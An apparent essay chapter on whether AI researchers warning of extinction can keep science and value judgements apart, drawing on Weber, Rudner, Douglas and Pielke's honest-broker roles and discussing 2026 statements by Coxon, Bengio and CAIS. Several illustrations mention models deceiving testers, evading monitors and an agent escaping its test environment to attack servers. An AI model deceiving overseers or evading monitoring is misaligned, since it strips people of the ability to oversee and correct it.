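Weber thought a teacher could make students face facts that are inconvenient for their own party, and he included facts inconvenient for his own opinions. By this standard, an AI researcher who fears extinction would have to report the tests in which models behaved well, and one who wants faster development would have to report the cases in which models escaped their restrictions. Weber especially disliked teachers who claim to "let the facts speak for themselves" while steering students towards a political conclusion. Later writers call a similar practice stealth issue advocacy.

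These rules apply only to what a professor says when teaching. Weber told the students that a professor who wanted to join political struggles could do so in the press, at meetings or wherever else he liked. Weber himself wrote on politics for newspapers during the First World War and gave campaign speeches for the new German Democratic Party in the winter of 1918–19. Tribe (2018), in *Max Weber's "Science as a Vocation"*, quotes Weber's remark that he was born for the pen and the speaker's platform, not for the lectern, a discovery he found somewhat painful.

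It isn't obvious what counts as a lectern in AI research. A thread on X is much more like the street, since anyone can reply. A senior researcher who decides junior staff's promotions and tells them which policy to support is much closer to Weber's professor. A technical report on a model's behaviour falls in between, because outsiders can criticise it but many readers will treat it as neutral.

Weber's argument also relies on open criticism to keep speakers honest, which works less well if, as Merton feared, the public can't check what experts tell them. Even then, speaking on television isn't always equivalent to lecturing students.

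### The problem of inductive risk

A more serious objection is that scientists can't keep values out of the answer. Dressel, in *Inductive risk*, defines the modern ideal as a rule that scientists should, as far as possible, avoid significant value judgements of a moral or political kind when making genuinely scientific choices. The philosopher Richard Rudner thought they had to make such judgements in order to do science at all. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued roughly as follows:

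1. Accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's job.
2. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough.
3. How strong the evidence must be depends on how bad it would be to make a mistake.
4. How bad a mistake would be is an ethical question.
5. So making value judgements is part of a scientist's job.

Rudner argued that we should want to be much surer that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles isn't faulty. He also wondered how sure the scientists who built the first atomic bomb had been that it wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and why they thought that was sure enough.

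Suppose a safety team must call a model either safe or dangerous, and that wrongly calling it safe would be *C* times as bad as wrongly calling it dangerous. To minimize expected harm, the team should call the model safe only if the probability that it is safe exceeds *C*/(*C* + 1), and no experiment on the model can determine *C*. The team needs to be more than 50% sure if the two mistakes are equally bad, and more than 99.9% sure if wrongly calling the model safe is 999 times as bad.

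A researcher who won't call AI dangerous until she is 95% sure is acting as if a false alarm were 19 times as bad as missing a real danger. That is a very odd set of priorities when the danger is extinction, though she may think of it as ordinary scientific caution.

### Should scientists report only probabilities?

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey agreed that scientists would have to make value judgements if they accepted hypotheses, but concluded in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that they should stop accepting them. In his view, their job is to say how probable a hypothesis is, and other people can then decide what to do.

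Suppose a scientist tests a sample from a batch of polio vaccine and finds no active virus. She might be confident enough to inject pet monkeys with it but not children. The hypothesis that the vaccine is free of active virus doesn't specify who will receive it, so she can't say how bad a mistake would be. The difficulty is greater for a general scientific law, which people may use in thousands of different decisions.

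Jeffrey also discussed skating on a frozen lake. Suppose a skater is 80% sure that the ice will hold. If falling in would be exactly as bad as an afternoon's skating would be good, the expected value of trying is 0.8 − 0.2, or 0.6, and she should skate. If the lake is far from help and falling in would be ten times as bad, the expected value is 0.8 − 2, or −1.2, and she should stay on the bank, even though a physicist who measured the ice could give her the same 80% in both cases.

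Jeffrey's position is attractive for AI. When Hubinger said that the chance of extinction within a decade was more than 10%, a minister, an insurer and a parent could each use his estimate in a different decision, and he didn't have to know what they valued.

Rudner had already answered this sort of proposal. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 10% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 10%, and must have decided that the evidence for that hypothesis was strong enough. As it stands, this answer isn't very convincing, because a skater can be 80% sure the ice will hold without first accepting a theory about how sure she is. It works better against someone who has to publish a number. An AI researcher might honestly be able to say "10%", "somewhere between 2% and 30%" or "I don't know", and she can foresee that people will react differently to each.

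In *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, Douglas strengthens the argument by looking at decisions that scientists make long before they calculate a probability. In a study completed in 1978, researchers gave rats dioxin, a toxic chemical, for two years and then examined slides of their livers. Over the next fourteen years, three other groups looked at the same slides and came to different conclusions about how many showed cancer. Counting too few tumours makes dioxin look safer than it is, while counting too many may lead governments to impose expensive rules for no good reason. An industry-sponsored re-examination in the 1990s helped weaken water-quality standards in Maine.

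Safety researchers make similar judgments when they read records of what a model did. If the model gives a false account of its own actions, one reader may call it deception and another may call it a mistake. A report that the model deceived its users in 4% of tests therefore depends on many small judgments like this. Scientists could try to estimate how uncertain each judgment was, but Douglas points out that they often lack the information to do so, and that they would also have to decide whether the estimates were good enough.

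Douglas argues more broadly that scientists, like everyone else, are responsible for considering what might go wrong. We blame reckless drivers even when they didn't mean to hurt anyone, because they should have thought about the risks. She sees no good reason to exempt scientists. We don't value truth so highly that we allow unlimited experiments on people, and nobody else can fully take over the job of thinking about scientists' mistakes. An outside overseer would need to follow every stage of the research and have the power to change it, and would also miss dangers that only specialists can see. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists realised that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and Hans Bethe worked out that the chance was infinitesimally small. Hardly anyone outside the project could have thought of the problem or solved it.

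This gives an AI researcher a duty to consider what would follow if her work is wrong in either direction, but it doesn't permit her to adjust the evidence. For Douglas, values can help determine how much evidence we should demand, but they can never replace it. A researcher who thinks extinction would be so terrible that governments should act on a 1% risk can say so. If she says the risk is 10% because 1% wouldn't frighten anyone, she is substituting her values for evidence.

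### Hedging the claim

Gregor Betz defended value-freedom in 2013 by proposing that scientists make their claims more cautious until no serious doubt remains. They can give a range, state their assumptions or say only that something is possible. For example, instead of announcing that a vaccine prevents asymptomatic infections, they might say that it does if those infections respond to it as symptomatic ones do. Betz thought that careful hedging could make a claim as certain as the fact that Africa is larger than Australia. Scientists would then have practically no chance of being wrong, so they would not need to weigh the consequences of a mistake. He modeled his proposal on the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which label their conclusions with levels of confidence.

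Unlike Jeffrey's proposal, this one doesn't require a probability, so a researcher can use it when she has no good way to calculate one. She can say that no known method would reliably control a superintelligence, and that nobody has shown that superintelligence is impossible.

But hedged statements are less informative. "AI might kill everyone" is safe to say because it holds whether the risk is 50% or one in a billion. A minister who hears only that will ask how likely it is, and the researcher then has to decide how far to go beyond what she can be certain of. That depends on whether it would be worse to say too little or to be wrong. Hedging therefore still leaves some value judgements, although there are fewer of them and readers can see them more easily.

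Steele argues in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* that, for practical reasons, scientists who advise on policy can't avoid making value judgements. Suppose a government form offers only "low", "medium" and "high", but a researcher's estimate is "between 2% and 30%". When she chooses a box, she has to consider what officials will do if her choice is wrong.

Most specialists now reject the value-free ideal, according to the philosopher Matthew Brown, though the question isn't completely settled. Its rejection matters less for public warnings than one might expect. Rudner and Douglas use the argument from inductive risk to show that values affect how much evidence a scientist demands. They don't show that a government can decide what to do from evidence alone, and Douglas explicitly agrees that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is". The argument therefore undermines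 the hope that laboratory work can be free of moral judgements but leaves intact Weber's distinction between a finding and a policy.

### Sorting the warnings of September 2026

The public statements that followed Coxon's resignation closely mixed scientific claims with political ones. *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (Hopkins, 2026) quotes a sentence from his first post, "Neither company is acting responsibly." *It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that he also argued that decisions about safety should not remain within company discussions. The table sorts these and other claims from that week, most of them paraphrased, into findings, forecasts, value judgements and policy demands.

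| Claim | Kind | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction (Marks) | Finding about people's beliefs | An anonymous survey of staff that most of them answer |
| Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence (Hubinger) | Finding | Access to the company's work, and agreement on what counts as a plan |
| The chance that AI kills all humans within a decade is over 10% (Hubinger) | Forecast | Reasons for each step between today's models and extinction |
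| Neither company is acting responsibly (Coxon) | Value judgement | A standard of responsible conduct, and evidence that both companies fall short of it |
| Preventing a global race may require a temporary ban on improving models (Coxon) | Forecast about means | Evidence that milder measures might fail and that a ban could work |
| Decisions about safety should not remain inside companies (Coxon) | Policy demand | An argument about who is entitled to impose risks on other people |
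| AI development should pause (the demand behind Sanders's promised bill) | Policy demand | A forecast, a judgement about acceptable risk, and a case that a pause would work |

Some statements don't fit a single category. Someone who says that companies are "gambling with our lives" is both reporting that they are taking a risk and condemning them for it. Coxon's advice not to underestimate the power of the technology, which Huamani reported, is an instruction, but it depends on an unstated forecast of how powerful the technology will become. Separating the parts is still useful, because someone may accept that the companies are taking a risk but deny that they are doing anything wrong.

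An accurate report of what experts believe about AI can be mistaken for evidence about AI itself. Open Magazine's *AI could kill us all* (2026) describes experts at AI companies as privately fearing a "double-digit" risk within a decade. This is a claim about what some people think, and "double-digit" covers everything from 10% to 99%.

#### "Over 10% within a decade"

Hubinger's figure is an estimate, though its numerical form makes it look like a measurement. There are no past cases to count, so anyone who wants to estimate the chance of catastrophe has to break it into steps or rely on a general impression of how things are going.

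Suppose three forecasters have read the same papers. The first thinks there is a 60% chance that someone builds a superintelligence within ten years, a 40% chance that its makers then fail to control it, and a 50% chance that this failure kills everyone. Multiplying these gives 12%. The second estimates 40%, 30% and 30%, which gives 3.6%, and the third estimates 80%, 50% and 60%, which gives 24%.

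There is better evidence for some steps than for others. Measurements of how quickly AI is improving bear directly on the first. Experiments on present models provide a little evidence about the second, and the third depends mostly on argument. The forecast is therefore a judgement based on some evidence, not a laboratory result. Governments rely on similar judgements about wars and financial crises, so this is no reason to dismiss it. The right way to challenge Hubinger's 10% figure is to ask about his reasons for it.

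#### "AI development should pause"

A demand for a pause needs much more than a forecast. One version of the argument is:

1. If AI development continues as it is, there is more than a 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade.
2. A pause would lower that chance, because researchers could use the time to learn how to control more capable systems.
3. Other countries would pause too, or the pause would lower the risk even if they didn't.
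4. The reduction in risk is worth more than the benefits people would lose by waiting.
5. No cheaper measure would do nearly as well.
6. So AI development should pause.

Hubinger's expertise is most relevant to the first two premises. A diplomat may know more than he does about the third, and an economist may know more about what a delay would cost.

The premise about other countries can reverse the conclusion. Suppose, using invented figures, that a one-year pause delays medicines that would have saved two million lives, but lowers the chance of extinction from 10% to 9%. With eight billion people alive, that reduction saves 80 million lives in expectation, far more than the delay loses. But if a less careful country takes the lead during the pause and the chance rises to 11% instead, the pause results in 80 million more deaths in expectation, in addition to the two million. Someone who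 fully accepts Hubinger's estimate could therefore still oppose a pause without being foolish or dishonest.

People who agreed on every forecast could still disagree about what to do. A patient with a fatal illness might accept a risk in the hope of a cure, when the parents of a healthy child would refuse the same risk. Someone who thinks it wrong to endanger people without their consent might want a pause even if continuing had larger expected benefits. Comparing policies by expected deaths is also a moral choice, since it treats a small chance of losing everyone as equivalent to the certain loss of a smaller number.

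A researcher can help without choosing between these views. Carrier (2021), in *What Does Good Science-Based Advice to Politics Look Like?*, recommends that scientists state social values as separate premises, without committing to them. A researcher might say, for instance, that if a country refuses to accept more than a 1% chance of extinction, present plans are too dangerous on her estimate. Readers who disagree can then tell whether they dispute her estimate or the 1% limit.

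### Conviction and responsibility

A researcher who has separated her scientific claims from her political ones still has to decide whether to make them in public. Weber considered a more general form of this problem in his 1919 lecture *Politics as Vocation*, where he distinguished two ways of acting ethically. Someone who follows an ethic of conviction (also translated as an "ethic of ultimate ends") does what she believes is right and leaves the results to God, while someone who follows an ethic of responsibility answers for the results she could have foreseen.

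Under the ethic of conviction, a researcher who expects the public to ignore her should warn them anyway. On this view, she knows people are in danger and shouldn't conceal it, and if they ignore her, that is their fault. This fits the argument that the public has a claim to know. Under the ethic of responsibility, she should consider what would happen if her warning failed. If she would lose the job in which she makes models safer, she may have good reason to wait, or to tell a regulator first.

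The ethics of conviction and responsibility differ more sharply when a warning could backfire, for example by persuading a government to race harder. Weber imagined telling a revolutionary trade unionist that his actions would strengthen the people who oppress his class. If the man followed an ethic of conviction, he wouldn't care, since he would blame the bad result on the world or on other people's stupidity. Someone who follows an ethic of responsibility can't use that excuse, because they have to take account of ordinary human failings. A researcher who follows it can't say that politicians *should* have understood her if she could easily have predicted that they wouldn't. The headline of The National's *AI could kill us all* (2026) is a fair sign of how little of a careful warning survives in the press.

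This doesn't make silence the responsible choice. Weber had insisted in 1904 that inaction has consequences too, and a researcher who keeps quiet must answer for those she could foresee. The greater difficulty is that she can foresee so little. Weber himself thought that political action regularly leads to results quite unlike what people intended. When she can't tell whether a warning would help or do harm, an ethic of responsibility gives her little guidance, and she may reasonably act on her conviction that people deserve the truth.

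Weber's own example was of some Germans who believed that truthfulness required them to publish official documents blaming their country for the war. He thought this one-sided selection had inflamed people and obscured the truth, and that only a full investigation by neutral people could have done any good. A researcher who has ten alarming messages from colleagues should take this objection seriously, since ten messages out of ten thousand could easily mislead. But Weber was hardly neutral about German guilt, and almost anyone with something to hide can call for a fuller investigation to delay disclosure.

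He also thought politics differs from other activities because it ultimately relies on force. A warning doesn't force anyone to do anything, but a ban on training powerful models would need inspectors, courts and police, and perhaps sanctions against other countries. A researcher who campaigns for a ban is therefore responsible for more than one who only describes the danger.

Weber refused to say which ethic people should follow. He suspected that nine out of ten of those who proclaimed their convictions were windbags who didn't understand what they were taking on. But he found it deeply moving when someone who truly felt responsible for the consequences of her actions reached a point where she could only say, as Martin Luther supposedly did, "Here I stand; I can do no other." At that point, he thought, the two ethics complete each other. An AI researcher might think hard about how her warning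 could go wrong, take precautions, and still find that she can't keep quiet.

### Speaking as a citizen

Under the principle of value-freedom, researchers must not present a policy recommendation as a scientific finding. "The science says we must pause" breaks this rule because no experiment could show how much risk people should accept. "There is no scientific case for a pause" often breaks it too. A sceptic who says this may mean only that nobody has proved that AI will kill us, and then assume without argument that governments should wait for proof.

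One reason to respect the rule is democratic. In *Du Bois' Democratic Defence of the Value Free Ideal*, Bright (2017) attributes to W. E. B. Du Bois, the American sociologist, the view that science has to remain value-free to play its proper part in a democracy. Voters who want different things all need facts they can trust. If voters who oppose a ban suspect that AI researchers choose their results to support one, they will stop listening to the results. Du Bois spent decades campaigning against racism, so he clearly didn't think that value-free science required scientists to stay out of politics.

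Audiences are unlikely to notice every distinction a researcher draws. A journalist may introduce her as an AI expert and then ask whether Congress should pass a bill, and many viewers will assume her expertise covers the answer. She can reduce the confusion by saying which parts of her argument she has studied and which parts anyone could judge as well as she can. If a headline then presents her political opinion as a scientific result, she can ask for a correction.

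A researcher doesn't have to keep her opinion on policy to herself. She can argue for a policy while disclaiming any special authority on such questions, as the Franck committee did in 1945.

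## Choosing between honest broker and advocate

The Franck committee argued for one way of using the atomic bomb, though it could have described several and left the decision to the Secretary of War. A researcher who has decided to speak about AI faces the same choice between arguing for one option and describing several. The usual guide to this choice is *The Honest Broker* (2007), in which the American political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. describes four roles that scientists can play in politics.

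### Pielke's four roles

Pielke asks readers to imagine a visitor who wants to know where to have dinner, an example Sheila Jasanoff (2008) retells in *Speaking Honestly to Power*, a critical review for *American Scientist*. A pure scientist explains only what a healthy diet contains. A science arbiter, like a hotel concierge, answers whatever the visitor asks. An issue advocate tries to steer the visitor to a favourite restaurant, while an honest broker describes all the restaurants so that the visitor can choose.

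Suppose a senator is considering a bill to pause AI development. The pure scientist has published a study of how often models deceive their testers, which the senator may never see. The arbiter, when asked, tells the senator whether current tests would catch a deceptive model. The advocate asks the senator to vote for the bill. The broker explains what would probably happen under a pause, a licensing system, compulsory testing and no new law, and who would lose from each.

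The term "honest broker" is a little misleading, because advocates can be honest too. In *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, a later outline of his framework, Pielke compares the broker to a travel website, which shows people where they could go without telling them where they should. He doubts that pure scientists exist, because almost everyone who pays for research expects it to be useful. He thinks democracies need advocates and that scientists have as much right as anyone else to campaign.

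### Tornadoes and abortion

The right role depends on the decision. In the chapter *Values*, Pielke (2007) considers whether people share the values relevant to that decision and how uncertain the facts are.

His illustration begins with 50 people in an auditorium who hear that a tornado is coming. They all want to live, so they need to know where it is heading and how soon it will arrive. Pannell Discussions' *Tornado politics and abortion politics* (2007) gives a version in which the basement is fairly safe and a distant shelter is completely safe, but anyone caught on the way there will probably die. If the shelter is ten minutes away and the tornado is thirty minutes away, a reliable forecast is enough for them to decide to go to the shelter. Then the same 50 people have to decide whether to allow abortion in their community. A doctor can tell them about fetal development and the safety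 of each procedure, but they will still disagree.

When people share the relevant values and uncertainty is low, which Pielke calls "tornado politics," a pure scientist or a science arbiter can supply all the science the decision needs. When people disagree about values or uncertainty is high, which he calls "abortion politics," a scientist who wants to be involved has to choose between being an honest broker and being an advocate.

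AI extinction fails both tests for tornado politics, even though nearly everyone wants to survive. Estimates of the danger differ widely, and so do opinions about what to give up to reduce it. Some narrower decisions pass both. If an AI agent has escaped its test environment and is attacking another company's servers, everyone responsible wants to stop it, and the engineers only have to work out how. AI policy includes both kinds of decision, so a researcher has to apply the tests to each one.

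Pielke thinks scientists go wrong when they treat abortion politics as tornado politics. He blames the linear model, in which scientists first agree about the facts, political agreement follows, and then governments act. He rejects it partly because research often uncovers new uncertainties, and partly because even when the facts are certain, they don't determine what to do. The model also gives each side a reason to fight over the science, because it implies that whoever wins the scientific argument gets to choose the policy.

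In *Devaluing Science*, a review in The New Atlantis, Jonathan Adler adds that scientists aren't the only ones to blame, because some laws build in the linear model. Under the US Clean Air Act, once the Environmental Protection Agency finds that a pollutant endangers health, it has to regulate, even if the required rules are impractical. This gives opponents of regulation a strong reason to attack the finding. AI companies' safety frameworks can create the same problem. If a company has promised to stop training when a model reaches some level of capability, the people who measure that capability also decide whether training stops, and both the company's investors and its critics will pressure them.

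### Advocacy in disguise

Pielke reserves his strongest criticism for a fifth role, stealth issue advocacy. *Stealth Issue Advocacy* (Pielke, 2010), a post about a US official's comments on climate, defines it as claiming to focus on science while really trying to advance a political agenda. Stealth advocacy damages trust in other scientists, whereas an open advocate for a pause can lose the argument without hurting anyone else's research. People who dislike the policy learn to distrust the science that supposedly requires it, and they may then ignore later findings, even ones unrelated to the policy. Stealth advocacy also leaves the values that actually divide the two sides undiscussed.

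One of Pielke's examples is the reaction to *The Skeptical Environmentalist* (2001), in which the Danish statistician Bjørn Lomborg argued that many environmental fears were exaggerated. Scientific American published several attacks on the book under a headline about science defending itself. Pielke thought a headline about one political perspective defending itself against another would have been more accurate, though it would have carried much less authority. He thought Lomborg's supporters also presented a political perspective as science.

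His claim about lost trust is a prediction, and he supports it partly by analogy. The Bush administration oversold its intelligence about Iraqi weapons, and both the administration and its intelligence agencies lost credibility afterwards. The analogy reasonably applies to AI researchers who present a personal estimate as a scientific result.

Readers can often recognise stealth advocacy. First Things' *Political Science* quotes a newspaper column saying that Pielke complains of experts who tell politicians that only one option makes scientific sense, exaggerate how much they know and dismiss opponents as unqualified or unscientific. Another sign is that a scientist's opinion of a study always matches her politics. *When Scientists Politicize Science* (Pielke, 2006) describes a disputed climate paper that scientists accepted if they opposed the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty to cut greenhouse gas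 emissions, and rejected if they supported it.

Word choice is a subtler sign of advocacy. The ecologist Robert Lackey objects when scientists describe a change in a landscape as "degradation", because the word implies that the earlier state was better. He thinks scientists sometimes do this without meaning to. In AI, the word "safe" raises the same problem. An evaluator who reports that a model failed all 40 tasks in a test of hacking ability is describing a result, but if she writes that the model is safe to release, she is also deciding how much risk other people should accept.

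A researcher can check whether she has mistaken her values for evidence by trying to name a different policy that a sensible person might choose while accepting all her facts. If she can't, she probably has. She can also ask whether she would find a study equally convincing if it supported the policy she opposes. Curry (2013) lists advice from Nicholas Steneck, a specialist in research integrity, who tells scientists to advocate only within their expertise, to say when they are giving a personal opinion and to avoid exaggeration. Taken strictly, the advice about expertise would stop almost everyone from advocating an AI policy, since hardly anyone is an expert on both neural networks and arms control. It seems better to read it as a rule about which claims a researcher may make *as* an expert.

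Researchers who avoid politics can still end up as advocates. Pielke warns that scientists who call themselves "science communicators" without thinking about their role can easily become stealth advocates. A researcher who says she is only raising awareness of extinction risk, but always mentions a pause and never an alternative, has become an advocate without noticing.

### Objections to the framework

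Jasanoff, who studies how science and politics shape each other, thinks Pielke's map is too simple. She argues that the line between tornado politics and abortion politics moves as people learn more. For example, burning a lot of fuel used to seem a private matter of lifestyle, but it became a public one when scientists learned what it does to the atmosphere. She also cites racial discrimination, which she says biology has shown to be unjustified, but that isn't a good example because discrimination would be wrong whatever biologists found.

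In *The Honest Broker*, Pielke accepts that the political dispute over stem cell funding could disappear if scientists found a way to make useful stem cells without destroying embryos. The equivalent in AI would be a method that reliably controls very capable systems. If everyone could see that such a method worked, much of the argument about pausing AI development would disappear. So researchers shouldn't assume that the current deadlock over values will last, because new experiments could end it.

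Jasanoff also denies that more options are always better. In 1984, a British commission chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock proposed allowing regulated research on human embryos only up to 14 days old. Nothing in biology makes day 14 morally decisive, but people who disagreed about embryos could accept the limit, and Jasanoff thinks it served both science and the public. A committee that proposed one clear limit on self-improving AI systems might do more good than one that described a dozen.

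Pielke can accept some of this, since he thinks narrowing the options is legitimate as long as people do it openly. The Warnock commission was a public body, and everyone knew it was making a recommendation. Its success is therefore a much weaker defence of a lone scientist who narrows the options while claiming to report the facts.

#### The thoughtful partisan

Decades earlier, the political scientist Charles Lindblom had doubted that any policy analyst could serve "the public interest" without taking sides, because nobody has the time, the information or the neutral point of view to do so. Dotson (2022), in *From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans?*, revives Lindblom's alternative, the thoughtful partisan. Thoughtful partisans admit that their work serves some people's interests and values, but they use it to help opposing groups find something they can agree on. Pielke insists that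 his framework has no further roles, so he would presumably have to call them advocates. Dotson thinks they differ from advocates because they aren't trying to reduce the public's choices.

His best example is the Toxics Use Reduction Institute in Massachusetts. Companies in the state pay fees for using toxic chemicals. Fees alone might tempt them to hide what they use or switch to something equally harmful but less well known. The institute's scientists help them find cheaper and less toxic substitutes. The scientists don't have to win an argument about exactly how dangerous each chemical is, and some companies that used to oppose regulation now support it.

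An AI researcher who wants a pause could do something similar. If officials refuse because they think China would cheat, she could work on ways to check from outside whether a data centre is training a forbidden model. She would still be a partisan, but a successful method would give her opponents a new option. Dotson concedes that this approach usually produces small steps. That is a serious weakness if catastrophe could come within a few years, although he points out that the Montreal Protocol, which phased out ozone-damaging chemicals, came about fairly quickly this way.

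#### Whether one person can be a broker

Pielke himself thinks it is very hard for one person to be an honest broker, or even a science arbiter, on a heated subject, because everyone has biases and nobody knows everything that matters to a policy. He recommends committees instead, ideally respected ones with good connections to government.

Committees reduce the problem but don't solve it. Garrard and colleagues (2016), writing about conservation science, argue that the distinction between brokering and advocacy rests on a mistaken idea of objectivity, though they agree that widening the options is important work. McClintock, in a thesis on climate communication, found that reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change contained a good deal that was not strictly factual and value-free. Probably no broker has ever met that strict standard. A more useful standard is whether people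 who want different policies could all use the work. A committee whose members disagree is more likely to meet it than one researcher working alone.

#### When time is short

The most important objection to honest brokering on AI is that neutrality helps whoever benefits from delay. Dotson writes that honest brokering can look feckless when politicians are failing to act. If companies keep building more powerful models while a committee compares the options, the companies get the policy they prefer by default.

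Pielke's partial answer is that scientific uncertainty is no reason to delay action, and that politicians should decide what to do about an uncertain risk instead of waiting for scientists to remove the uncertainty. A broker can also tell them when each option will expire. Suppose a treaty would take three years to negotiate and inspections another year to set up, and the researcher thinks superintelligence might arrive in five years. Governments that want to keep the treaty as an option have to start within a year. Saying so is part of a broker's job, because she is there to clarify which choices people have, and listing the treaty without the deadline would mislead them.

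This means that urgency alone doesn't force a researcher to become an advocate, though it doesn't fully answer the objection. A politician can learn the date from the broker and still do nothing, whereas an advocate would organise voters to punish inaction. Urgency matters most when the researcher has good reason to think that politicians already understand their options and are ignoring them.

### From science to advocacy by degrees

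The climate scientist Simon Donner proposed in 2014 that scientists should treat science and advocacy as two ends of a continuum. They should choose their position on it deliberately, after examining their own motives and the research on how people respond to scientists. The statements in this table, which use invented figures, run from one end to the other.

| Statement | What the speaker has added |
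|---|---|
| The model evaded its monitor in 4 of 100 tests | Judgements about what counts as evasion |
| More capable models will probably evade monitors more often | A forecast from present models to later ones |
| There is a 10% chance of catastrophe within ten years | Several more forecasts, most with little direct evidence |
| That risk is too high | A judgement about how much risk people should accept |
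| Governments should slow AI development | A general direction for policy |
| Congress should pass this bill | A claim that one measure is better than the alternatives |

Donner's continuum is more realistic than Pielke's four separate roles, because a single interview can include every statement in the table. It also makes it harder to hide behind a label, since a researcher who calls herself a scientist rather than an advocate still has to say how far down the table she has gone. But the continuum has no obvious place for the honest broker, who may discuss bills in great detail without supporting any of them. Pielke's framework is more useful for describing how people handle policy options, and Donner's for showing how many judgements a speaker has made before she reaches those options.

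### Placing some AI cases

#### The International AI Safety Report

At a summit in Britain in 2023, world leaders asked for a shared scientific assessment of advanced AI. The second edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), appeared in February 2026. More than 100 experts contributed, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated an advisory panel. The writers had full control of the content and made no specific policy recommendations.

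The report mostly serves as a science arbiter, answering factual questions about what AI can do, which risks it creates and how well safeguards work. The part on managing risk is closer to brokering, since it covers companies' practices, technical safeguards, models that anyone can download, and ways to make society more resilient. A full broker would also compare these with a pause, a licensing system and a treaty, but no section of the report is devoted to those.

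The report makes no recommendations, but its choice of topics still reflects values. The 2025 edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and AI's effects on the environment. The 2026 edition leaves these out to concentrate on risks from the most capable systems, partly because a United Nations panel is covering a broader range of issues. This is a reasonable division of labour, and Weber would have accepted it, since he thought researchers' values could guide which questions they study. But it affects what a minister who reads only one report will worry about.

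The best reason to trust the assessment is that people who disagree worked on it. Its senior advisers included Geoffrey Hinton, as well as Arvind Narayanan and Thomas Dietterich, who have both criticised parts of the case for worrying about extinction. Industry reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The assessment also fairly describes the difficulty facing governments. Acting early can lock in measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive evidence can leave people exposed to serious harm. The assessment is right not to say which mistake is worse, because that isn't an arbiter's role.

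#### Yoshua Bengio

Yoshua Bengio, who chairs that report, is a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and one of the most cited researchers in the world. He is also a prominent campaigner. While chairing the first edition, he argued on his own website for investment in safety, regulation and treaties. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, he wrote that governments can't wait until dangerous systems exist, because laws and treaties take years or decades to put in place.

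Bengio is therefore a science arbiter as chair of the report and an issue advocate elsewhere. *Steve Schneider Responds* (Pielke, 2010) reproduces a letter in which the climate scientist Stephen Schneider defended a rule that permits this. Schneider thought advocacy had no place in formal assessments, but that scientists could hold political positions as citizens. Bengio seems to respect this boundary. When asked about policy in Transformer's interview *Yoshua Bengio*, he answered as an AI researcher and not as chair, and the report carries a notice that it doesn't necessarily represent his views.

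Bengio has ultimate responsibility for the report and oversaw it from beginning to end, and critics are right that he can't put his opinions aside by announcing which job he is doing. But requiring chairs to have no opinion on AI policy would be worse, because governments would have to choose people who had thought little about the subject or who kept their opinions quiet. Critics know what Bengio wants, so they can search the report for signs of it.

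Bengio's writing is more open to criticism than his two jobs. In the same essay, he says that rational people should follow "scientific decision theory, which leads to the precautionary principle". Decision theory alone doesn't lead to that principle. It is a method for combining probabilities with values, so someone who cares more about curing diseases soon, or who thinks catastrophe very unlikely, could follow it faithfully and reject a slowdown. Adler makes the same point about environmental policy, describing precaution as a strategy for handling uncertain risks and not a scientific result. Bengio advocates openly in the essay, so he isn't a stealth advocate, but in that sentence he uses the authority of science to support a value judgement.

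He also co-chairs the United Nations panel. In July 2026, he said that science can't currently guarantee that increasingly capable AI won't cause catastrophic harm (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026). This fits an arbiter's role, since it is accurate and supports no particular policy. Still, science can't give that guarantee about many things, and a listener may take the statement to mean that AI companies should have to prove their products safe, which is a respectable position but needs a separate argument.

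#### The extinction statement of 2023

The one-sentence statement in which researchers and executives called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority is mild issue advocacy. More than 350 people signed it at first, according to The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn*. The statement proposes no law, but by ranking AI with pandemics and nuclear war, the signatories were asking governments to choose one priority over others. It also lacks the probability and reasons that a warning needs. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), the San Francisco non-profit that organised the statement, said it also wanted people to know how many experts shared the concern.

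The signatories of the one-sentence 2023 statement could agree on it because it left everything else open. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Dan Hendrycks, who runs CAIS, both signed it. Three and a half years later, Hendrycks was organising a campaign against Anthropic. A politician who had read the statement as support for any particular policy would have been badly mistaken.

The accompanying press release is more open to criticism. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the organisers wrote that a historic coalition of experts was "establishing" extinction risk as one of the world's most important problems, but signatures alone can't establish that.

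#### The Center for AI Safety in 2026

CAIS does research, trains people for the field and campaigns, and has openly described advocacy as part of its mission since at least 2023. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic went public, CAIS published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories say that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, that it has weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for regulation that serves its own interests, and that it "is not a safe AI company". *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that more than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November.

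CAIS is openly acting as an issue advocate in this statement. Words such as "reckless" would be a fault in a research paper, but this is clearly not one. Some of its charges are easy to check. In *‘Not a safe AI company’*, Constantin (2026) reports CAIS's complaint that in February Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and anyone can compare the two versions of the policy. Whether the company is reckless depends on what one thinks its rivals would do if it stopped.

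The signatories include Joep Meindertsma, who founded the campaign group PauseAI, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. They want incompatible policies, so readers of the statement learn which company to distrust but very little about what to do instead. Several of the most famous names are mathematicians, and some signatories are novelists. They are entitled to sign as citizens, but a Fields Medal isn't evidence about corporate safety, and a headline about prizewinners can lead readers to think it is.

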